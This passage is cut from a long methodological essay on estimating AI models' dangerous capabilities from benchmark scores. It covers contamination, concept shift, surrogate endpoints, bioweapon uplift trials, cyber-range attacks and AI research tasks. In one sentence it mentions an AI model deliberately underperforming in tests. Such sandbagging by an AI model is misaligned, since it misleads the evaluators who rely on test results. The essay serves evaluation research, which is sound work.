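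For the strongest AI models, 80% horizons are more practical to compare because these horizons are short enough for METR's tasks to measure. The first prediction of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. That would be a substantial miss if both figures were for the same version, but METR tested an early version, and the prediction was for the version Anthropic launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that the launch version did much better than the early one on some cybersecurity tests, so the comparison does not settle whether the regression failed.

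Changing the tasks can also change the target. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 37.7 hours, with an interval from 21.6 to 62.4, on the machine-learning problems of the WeirdML benchmark. Measurements on the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 can narrow the intervals for strong AI models, but a formula fitted to the old horizons may not predict the new ones.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of human time on tasks longer than those tested so far. Cotra says it might rise more slowly because most projects that take months can be divided into shorter pieces. AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might then also make steady progress on much larger projects. In that case, a straight line from capability to log horizon would underestimate the time horizons of the strongest AI models. Cotra doubts that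 dividing projects up will fully work, because doing it well for a six-month project might take two months.

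## When benchmark scores and the target capability come apart

Suppose testers have run three old AI models on a textbook exam, a hands-on test in a simulated laboratory, and a trial of real laboratory work, which is the target. A new AI model has scores on only the first two.

| AI model | Textbook score | Hands-on score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 |
| Old 2 | 40 | 39 | 20 |
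| Old 3 | 60 | 61 | 30 |
| New | 90 | 50 | ? |

For the old AI models, the target is exactly half the textbook score, while a regression on the hands-on score misses each target by less than one point. Leave-one-out cross-validation favors the textbook regression, which has an RMSE of 0 compared with 1.8 for the hands-on regression. For the new AI model, the textbook regression predicts 45 and the hands-on regression predicts about 25. The two scores never differed by more than one point on the old AI models, so the old data contain almost no information about which score better predicts the target when they differ by 40 points.

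If the target follows the hands-on score, an analyst who uses only textbook scores will run into concept shift. The target was 50% of the textbook score for every old AI model but is 28% of it for the new one, because the textbook and hands-on scores no longer rise together. The laboratory work and its relation to hands-on skill have not changed. Concept shift therefore depends on which proxies are in the regression. If the regression includes both scores, the same change is covariate shift, but that does not help the analyst, because no old AI model had a textbook score near 90 and a hands-on score near 50.

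### Two worlds with the same old data

The example generalizes to an argument about all selection rules.

1. In world T, the target is half the textbook score. In world H, it is half the hands-on score, and measurement errors of half a point turned 10.5, 19.5 and 30.5 into 10, 20 and 30. Both worlds produce exactly the numbers in the table.
2. A selection rule that uses only those numbers must give the same estimate $e$ in both worlds.
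3. The new AI model's true target value is 45 in world T and 25 in world H.
4. Whatever $e$ is, its errors in the two worlds add up to at least 20:

$$|45 - e| + |e - 25| \geq 20$$

Any such rule, including cross-validation, nested cross-validation and information criteria, is therefore wrong by at least 10 points in one of the two worlds. Choosing an estimator at random doesn't help, because the average error over the two worlds is still at least 10 points. A ridge regression on both proxies with a penalty of 0.1 predicts about 35, which is wrong by about 10 points in both worlds and is close to the lowest error that can be guaranteed.

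One objection is that world T fits the old data better, since world H needs three measurement errors. The strength of this objection depends on the noise. If measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the old data are $e^{0.75/(2\sigma^2)}$ times as likely in world T as in world H, where 0.75 is the sum of the three squared errors. That ratio is 4.5 when $\sigma$ is half a point but only 1.1 when $\sigma$ is 2 points, and rerunning an ordinary benchmark can easily change a score by 2 points.

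Another objection is that the argument would count against any prediction, since one can always imagine a world that matches the past and differs tomorrow. Most such worlds are far-fetched, but it is quite plausible that laboratory work depends more on hands-on skill than on textbook knowledge. The argument matters little when the proxies agree. For example, if a new AI model scores 70 on both tests, the target is 35 in either world.

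An analyst rarely has to rely on the score matrix alone. Knowledge of the mechanism, or a few measurements of the target, may rule out one of the two worlds. This is consistent with the argument, which only covers rules that use only the score matrix. How much the extra evidence helps depends on which AI models it concerns. If target measurements have a standard error of 2 points, one measurement of the new AI model separates the two worlds by ten standard errors. On old-style AI models, whose two scores differ by a point, the worlds differ by only half a point, so it would take 64 further measurements to separate them by two standard errors.

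Knowledge of the mechanism is less decisive because it comes from observations made with older AI models. If observers saw novices fail mostly at handling equipment, that favours world H, but a new model might help in a different way, for instance by spotting mistakes on video. In case (c), where nobody can measure the target, the analyst has to rely on this knowledge alone.

### Underspecification

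Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in their own systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a fitting procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. A good predictor may be among them, but held-out scores cannot show which one it is. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the data reward the wrong predictor. For example, one image classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the data, so any accurate classifier would have learned to use them.

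Their simplest example is an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Infections grow at 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$ and when $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$. Yet in the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48%. When D'Amour and colleagues started their fitting program at different values of $D$, the fits matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists can use domain knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, to rule out one of the possibilities.

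A second example is closer to a score matrix. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates, so each formula used a different selection of one variant from each cluster of similar ones, much as an analyst might pick one of several similar maths benchmarks. All the formulas did about equally well on held-out people from the mostly British population used for fitting. On people from other backgrounds, the formulas' errors differed far more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135. The correlation was low partly because the formulas performed so similarly on the first test that there was little to rank, but an analyst choosing among the top few estimators usually faces the same problem.

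The same approach can reveal underspecification in a capability estimate. The analyst collects estimators with nearly equal held-out error and compares their estimates for the new AI model. If the estimates differ widely, the data are not enough to determine which one is right. Agreement is less informative because the estimators may share an assumption. For example, ten formulas that all use the textbook score could all give about 45.

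### Why an old relation stops holding

Let the old relation be $t = a + bx$. Suppose that something about the new AI model adds $\Delta x$ to its proxy score and $\Delta t$ to its target value, compared with an old-style AI model of the same underlying strength. The old formula then overestimates the target by

$$b\,\Delta x - \Delta t$$

Inflation that is equal for all AI models does not harm the predictions, because the fitted constant $a$ absorbs it. Some known weaknesses of benchmarks are closer to this harmless kind. For example, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rephrasing the questions lowered most AI models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. Inflation harms the predictions when it differs between AI models, especially between old and new ones.

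Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions enter the training data. It raises the benchmark score $x$ without changing the target capability $t$. When developers gather text from the web, they may collect the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that some developers include the questions deliberately to get a higher score.

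*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how uneven contamination is. The researchers tested four base models, which are AI models trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If it reproduced another question from the same test word for word, along with the reference answer, they counted that question as leaked. They also recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

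| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a coding test | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

Adjusting for leaked questions moves ERNIE from first place to last among the four models. This is strong evidence of contamination, but the adjusted scores are poor estimates of capability because they give no credit for leaked questions, which a model might have solved anyway. On the school maths test GSM8K, 80.1% of the questions leaked, and the adjustment cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. ERNIE therefore solved about 86% of the 19.9% of questions that were not counted as leaked. Either it could have done nearly as well without the leak, or the method missed many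 leaked questions. The adjusted ranking does not establish which of the four models is the most capable.

A developer can also train towards a benchmark without using its questions, for example by writing similar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for this with DeepSWE, a set of software tasks whose makers, according to Epoch AI, wrote them from scratch to limit contamination. On versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so inflated original scores may not explain the whole drop. Both AI models lost a similar amount, so a comparison between them would change little. An estimator fitted to older AI models that had no such training would be more at risk of error.

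The best evidence of a difference between old and new AI models comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which compared 56 base models on GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, both gaps shrank to about half a point. They also created similar gaps by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

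The newer AI models apparently scored higher on MMLU because they were better at its multiple-choice format, and probably not because they had memorized questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage when the test measured which answer they assigned the highest probability. They gained one when the researchers turned the same questions into multiple-choice items like those in MMLU.

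Some of the gain is still real, because the extra maths training consisted of about 600,000 examples, enough to teach some maths as well as the style of the test. An estimator fitted to the old relation stays accurate only if such training raises the target as much as that relation implies. It may do so if the target is school maths, but for laboratory work $\Delta t$ could be close to zero.

Unequal preparation also weakens the agreement between benchmarks, which every estimator relies on. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 AI models on 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of AI models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.52). After every AI model received the same training for each benchmark, agreement rose to about 88% of pairs (tau of 0.76). These were open-weight AI models with at most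 14 billion parameters, and the much larger ones at the frontier may behave differently.

An analyst cannot correct for all this by subtracting a fixed number of points from every new AI model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a small maths model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. The gap almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel trained each model on the benchmark's questions, rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common one. But one version, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept an advantage, so a fixed discount would have underestimated it.

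A model can also have a capability but score poorly because the test is unfamiliar. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at first on a medical diagnosis benchmark but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice. A low score on a new and unusual target test could likewise partly reflect the test's format.

Specialized training can cause errors in either direction. If a developer trains an AI model mainly on laboratory protocols, $\Delta t$ may be large while $\Delta x$ on general benchmarks stays near zero, so the old formula gives an underestimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that its capability index may overestimate AI models whose developers optimized for benchmarks and give low values to specialized models that are very capable in their own field.

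Added tools can also make the old formula's estimate too low if the target test allows them and the proxy tests do not. An AI model that can search the literature and run code may do much better on the target test with no change in its proxy scores. The estimate would also be too low for an AI model that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### Correlations over time and across developers

If these causes are at work, correlations between benchmarks should change from one generation of AI models to the next. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this on scores from 2019 to 2025. The table shows the average correlation among four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH) and the share of variance explained by their first principal component.

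| Release period | AI models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, and Krakauer suggests that specialization and tool use caused it. There are far too few data to confirm this. A correlation of 0.43 from four AI models has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.98.

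The correlation can also fall without any change in what the benchmarks measure. If two benchmarks measure the same capability with equal noise, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{V}{V + N}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the capability among the AI models and $N$ is the variance of the noise. When the AI models differ less from one another, $V$ shrinks and $r$ falls. To go from 0.90 to 0.43, the standard deviation of capability only has to shrink to 29% of its earlier value. Something like this is likely when three of the four benchmarks are close to saturation.

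Krakauer also removed each period's main component and correlated what was left of the scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. This fits the idea that maths and science skills had begun to separate, although the result again depends on very few AI models.

Pooling all the AI models can hide such changes. In the pooled data, the first component of the four benchmarks accounts for more than 90% of the variance through 2025. Much of this is due to the general rise in scores over time. Across five benchmarks, removing the trend with release date lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Epoch AI, which finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. A high pooled correlation is therefore weak evidence that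 two benchmarks will rank this year's AI models in the same order.

Developers' models also differ in their mix of strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the second principal component of benchmark scores is roughly a tendency, seen in Anthropic's Claude models, to do well on agentic tasks and badly on vision and maths. The component is only borderline significant, but it agrees with the errors that Ho and colleagues found when they predicted Claude models' scores from a single index. If only one developer's models have results on the target, a regression fitted to them will apply that developer's usual mix of strengths to every developer's models.

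The type of training can matter even more. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 24 base models and 22 chat models and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, which tests whether an AI model resists harmful requests, the correlation was −0.51 for base models and 0.08 for chat models. An estimator fitted to the base models would predict that more capable chat models resist harmful requests less, which the chat model data do not support.

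### Selecting on a stand-in target

In case (c), the analyst ranks estimators by how well they predict a stand-in $s$ instead of the target $t$. Let $d = t - s$ be the gap between the two. Expanding the squares gives the true difference in expected loss between two estimators, $f$ and $g$:

$$L_t(f) - L_t(g) = \big[L_s(f) - L_s(g)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\,(f - g)\big]$$

Here $L_t$ is the expected squared error on the target and $L_s$ the expected squared error on the stand-in. A held-out test on the stand-in estimates the bracket but not the last term. If the gap between the stand-in and the target averages zero and is unrelated to the disagreement between the estimators, the last term is zero and the stand-in ranks the estimators correctly, even though individual estimates may be far from the target. The ranking can be wrong if the stand-in is too high or too low on average and one estimator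 tends to give higher estimates than the other. It can also be wrong if the gap is largest for the AI models on which the estimators disagree.

For the new AI model from the start of this section, suppose the stand-in is a written exam on laboratory practice that follows the textbook score. The stand-in's value is 45 and the true target is 25. The textbook estimator gives 45 and the hands-on estimator gives about 25, so their squared errors on the stand-in are 0 and about 400. The last term is $-2 \times (-20) \times 20 = 800$, so the true difference is $-400 + 800 = 400$ in favour of the hands-on estimator. Running the stand-in on the new AI model would have made the analyst more confident in the wrong estimator.

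Errors shared by the proxies and the stand-in are especially hard to notice. Song and colleagues predict scores on SWE-bench Verified and three other agentic benchmarks from short test items, with an average error below 4 points. If the aim is to learn how well an AI model does real software work, SWE-bench Verified is itself a stand-in. Some of their items come from HumanEval, the benchmark that leaked most in two of the four base models above. If a developer's training data contained many public coding problems, the scores on the items and on SWE-bench Verified could both be too high. The prediction would still look accurate, but the estimate of how well the model does real software work would also be too high.

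A benchmark's name is little help in choosing a stand-in for the target capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly with each other. Capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for other capabilities as with those for their own. The accuracy score on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other tests of bias. An analyst who used that score as a stand-in for bias could predict it well from reasoning scores but learn little about bias.

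Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. A multiple-choice stand-in may therefore be easy to predict from multiple-choice proxies partly because they share a format. Low held-out error would then not be evidence that the stand-in or the proxies measure the target.

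### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked for decades on the problem of using one measurement to stand in for another. A trial that waits to see which patients survive or become disabled can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the true endpoint.

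*Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, gives Prentice's main criterion as a formula for the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint. For a single test score it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s, z] = \mathbb{E}[t \mid s]$$

where $z$ is the treatment group. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment must not change the expected outcome. If $z$ instead stands for the way a developer trained an AI model, the criterion says that two AI models with the same stand-in score have the same expected target value, however their developers trained them. In other words, there must be no concept shift between kinds of training.

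To apply the criterion, researchers usually check four conditions. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists them:

1. The treatment significantly improves the true endpoint.
2. The treatment significantly improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true endpoint are significantly correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment's effect on the true endpoint is no longer significant.

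Too little data makes the fourth condition easy to meet. With six AI models in each of two groups, the remaining difference between the groups would have to exceed about 1.3 standard deviations of the scatter to count as significant, so a smaller but still serious difference would pass. Taken literally, however, the criterion requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

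A correlation between a surrogate and the true outcome can also be misleading when both have a common cause. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that this can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

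The same could happen with AI models. Suppose that three AI models have stand-in scores of 40, 60 and 80 and target values of 20, 30 and 40, because greater overall strength raises both. Their developer then drills all three on exam questions, which weakens their practical skill. The stand-in scores rise to 50, 70 and 90, and the target values fall to 15, 25 and 35. Both before and after the drilling, each additional point of stand-in score goes with an additional half point of target value. A formula fitted before the drilling would predict that it raised every target value by 5, but it lowered each one by 5. The formula fails because the correlation came from differences in overall strength, and drilling raises the stand-in score without raising overall strength.

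Medical researchers can look for such reversals in past trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. An analyst in case (b) can similarly use the old AI models to check whether the relation between stand-in and target differs between developers or kinds of training. In case (c) no AI model has a measured value for the target, so the analyst cannot test Prentice's criterion and has to argue for it from what is known about the task.

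## Evidence on biological, cyber and AI research capabilities

To check an estimator of a dangerous capability, an analyst needs AI models that have both benchmark scores and a direct measurement of that capability. Few such models exist for hacking, AI research or help with biological weapons.

### Biology: help for novices

The usual target in biology is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as a ratio,

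$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

where HAI is the performance of people with the AI model and H that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no help. To estimate the ratio for a new AI model without another trial, they propose the regression

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

where each $BM_j$ is a score on a public benchmark and $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. For biology, they suggest combining tests of instruction-following with graduate-level biology exams.

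The review does not estimate this regression, and the reviewed trials would hardly support it. Its list of public studies has nine entries, eight on biological, chemical or similar weapons and one on hacking. Only five give a numerical ratio.

| Task | AI model | $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan for acquiring a bioweapon, first trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 |
| Written plan for acquiring a bioweapon, later trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 |
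| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |
| Planning an attack, 15 teams | Not listed | 0.94 |
| Research questions on biological threats, 100 people | Not listed | 1.15 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 in two trials of what looks like the same kind of task. Its benchmark scores are the same in both trials, so a regression on those scores must give one estimate for both. The best single estimate is 1.8, which is off by 0.3 in each trial, a large error when the ratios of the three AI models in the later trial span only 1.0. Giving each of the five trials its own constant would account for such differences, but with only nine ratios, it would leave four degrees of freedom for estimating the effects of the benchmarks.

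The ratio $U$ is also awkward to regress. If nobody in the control group succeeds, $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning flag, but least squares cannot use an infinite value. A high baseline also limits how large $U$ can be. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed that Anthropic set a threshold of five times the internet baseline in a trial where that baseline was 25%. If scores stop at 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 4. It would be safer to estimate the two groups' success rates separately and then divide.

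### From written tests to the laboratory

All these trials involved plans, answers or other work on paper. The trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues is much closer to the real target, because its 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). $U$ is therefore 0.79, but one more success in the AI group would have raised it to 0.99.

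The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a ratio of 1.24 (p = 0.059). A post hoc analysis pooling the tasks gave a ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against very large uplift from the AI models of mid-2025, but it was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.9%.

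AI models of that generation appeared far more helpful on written tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% in their own specialities. The test's makers reported 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, released two months before the laboratory trial began. Using the written ratio to predict the laboratory ratio would have overestimated it about threefold. However, the two studies used different people and tasks, so the difference in format may not explain the whole gap, and the intervals around both ratios are wide.

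Analysts choosing a written test as a proxy can draw on Ho and Berg's comparison of the three public benchmarks that developers reported most often in mid-2025. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the others because its questions cover practical know-how that is hard to find online. LAB-Bench is about general biology research. Some of its questions ask the model to find an error that the test's makers inserted into a published protocol, but a real novice could look up the correct version. WMDP mostly resembles a science quiz. Both LAB-Bench and WMDP were also largely saturated by mid-2025.

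This argument about content is sensible, but it doesn't test an estimator. No developer had reported a laboratory trial at that point, so there were no trial results to regress on the three scores. Ho and Berg also think that a low score is good evidence of low risk, while a high score is ambiguous. If so, a regression would have small errors for weak AI models and large errors for strong ones, and its average error across all models would understate its error on the newest.

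A newer option is the Bio Capabilities Index from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It applies the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index to biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and newer ones in which AI agents do multi-step work. SecureBio's public dashboard covers nine developers and more than a dozen measures. SecureBio runs every test under the same settings, which removes much of the noise from combining different testers' scores.

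A biology index should be a better proxy for uplift than a general index if the two diverge for some AI models and uplift follows the biology scores. Nobody has published a regression of laboratory results on either index. Fitting one would require trial results for each of several AI models.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to decide whether a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. Experts rate each task on 18 characteristics, such as its complexity and the materials it requires, and a formula turns the ratings into a similarity $S$. A second formula gives the probability that the safe task is a valid proxy:

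$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S)}}$$

In their worked example, $S$ is 0.78, and the invented values $\beta_0 = 0.75$ and $\beta_1 = 1.59$ give a probability of 88%. The same values give 68% when $S$ is zero, so most of the confidence comes from the constant and not from the resemblance between the tasks. "Valid" is also a weak standard here. It means a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Distinguishing an observed correlation of that size from zero at the usual 5% level would take about 62 pairs of trials.

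### Cyber: helping people and acting alone

In cyber security, a regression can predict either how much an AI model helps a human attacker or what the model can do as an agent without human guidance. There is hardly any evidence on the first. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues includes only one hacking study, in which Meta had 62 employees attempt a challenge without an AI model and then with one. Meta found no significant effect, and the review gives no ratio for it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting this kind of uplift from coding benchmarks such as HumanEval together with tests of exploit-writing. HumanEval is a risky choice because some base models can reproduce many of its questions from memory.

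Agents are easier to test because the tests need no human participants. The most common tests are short, self-contained hacking puzzles with a hidden string of text as the answer. Cyber ranges are more realistic. They are simulated networks in which the agent must work through a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones.

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported results for seven AI models on a 32-step test in a simulated company network. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was much slower on a seven-step test that simulated industrial controls, where the most recent models completed between one and two steps on average. A model's cyber score on one kind of network may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance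 on another.

Each generation of models did better than the last on the company network at the same budget. Any proxy that rises with each generation, including release date, would rank them correctly. The results are therefore consistent with a general capability index, but they do little to show whether a specialised cyber index would predict better. Testing that requires models that are unusually good or bad at hacking for their general capability.

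The token budget matters nearly as much as the AI model. With ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps instead of 9.8. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. An estimator that predicts range results from a benchmark score alone cannot account for the gain from a larger budget, so the target has to specify a budget.

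Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles but completed only three attacks in ten. The two rates can differ this much because a complete attack requires every step to succeed. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing all of them is $p^{32}$, which is 3% when $p$ is 0.90 and 72% when $p$ is 0.99. Real steps are not independent, and agents can retry, but a proxy close to saturation can still rise by a few points while the chance of a complete attack rises many times over.

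Cyber ranges are also imperfect stand-ins for real networks. The institute's ranges had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there shows that an agent can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

### AI research: checkable tasks and judgement

AI research has more data than the other two targets, mostly from tasks with answers that a program can check. METR suspected in 2025 that such tasks overstate what AI models can do. METR (2025) had measured a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet experienced software developers in METR's randomised trial worked more slowly when they could use AI, including on tasks of about that length. METR hypothesised that AI models do better on automatically scored tasks because AI developers train them with automatic scorers.

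The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested AI models on checkable tasks and on tasks that require judgement. The growth continued on checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent AI models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

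Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six AI models tasks from its own work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard expected of an employee.

Results in which every AI model fails are informative about the target capability but useless for choosing an estimator, because a formula that always predicts failure fits them perfectly. That formula will keep predicting correctly until the first AI model passes. Graded scores would help, because an analyst could then check whether AI models with higher proxy scores come closer to passing.

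METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model gives graded results. The Decoder reports that the six AI models started from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that a 1% gain costs around $2,500 when humans do the work, but considers this figure very uncertain.

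Only those last two AI models got a meaningful result. If an index ranked both above the other four, that would be some evidence in its favor, but a random ranking would do the same one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to pick two AI models out of six.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the most detailed measurements of real research work. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents completed tasks for its own researchers without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

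The figures behind the average vary widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing AI models | 29% |
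| Writing code for inference (running finished AI models) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports smaller differences between the broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

A single capability index cannot represent such a spread. The choice of tasks can also change the average for the same agents. The success rate is 52% if half the tasks are monitoring and half are inference code, but 65.5% if three quarters are monitoring. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, so its figures may reflect both changes. If researchers delegate harder work as their trust grows, the figures understate the agents' improvement.

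### Naam's comparison with the index

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that capability indices badly overstate how well AI agents do this real work. Analysts often convert an index score into a METR time horizon, such as the 80% horizon, which is the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Among the AI models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch AI's index. Naam compared index-based estimates with the 80% horizon for work inside two companies. At OpenAI, the horizon was about 16 minutes after he corrected for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and the index-based estimate was 33 times as long. At Google, the horizon was about nine minutes, and the estimate was 41 times as long.

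A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 25 index points, which is nearly two years of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures. In the opening section's terms, the estimator may predict the stand-in $s$ quite well, with nearly all the error coming from the gap between $s$ and the target $t$.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure human time. METR times generally skilled people, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, the same work counts as a much shorter task in those estimates. Applying the full factor of ten would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3.

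Errors in METR's human times could account for some of the remaining discrepancy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But counting the human attempts that failed would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the discrepancy. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

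Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has risen far more slowly than the index implies. His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. We can fit METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month if we place the two groups of tasks at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
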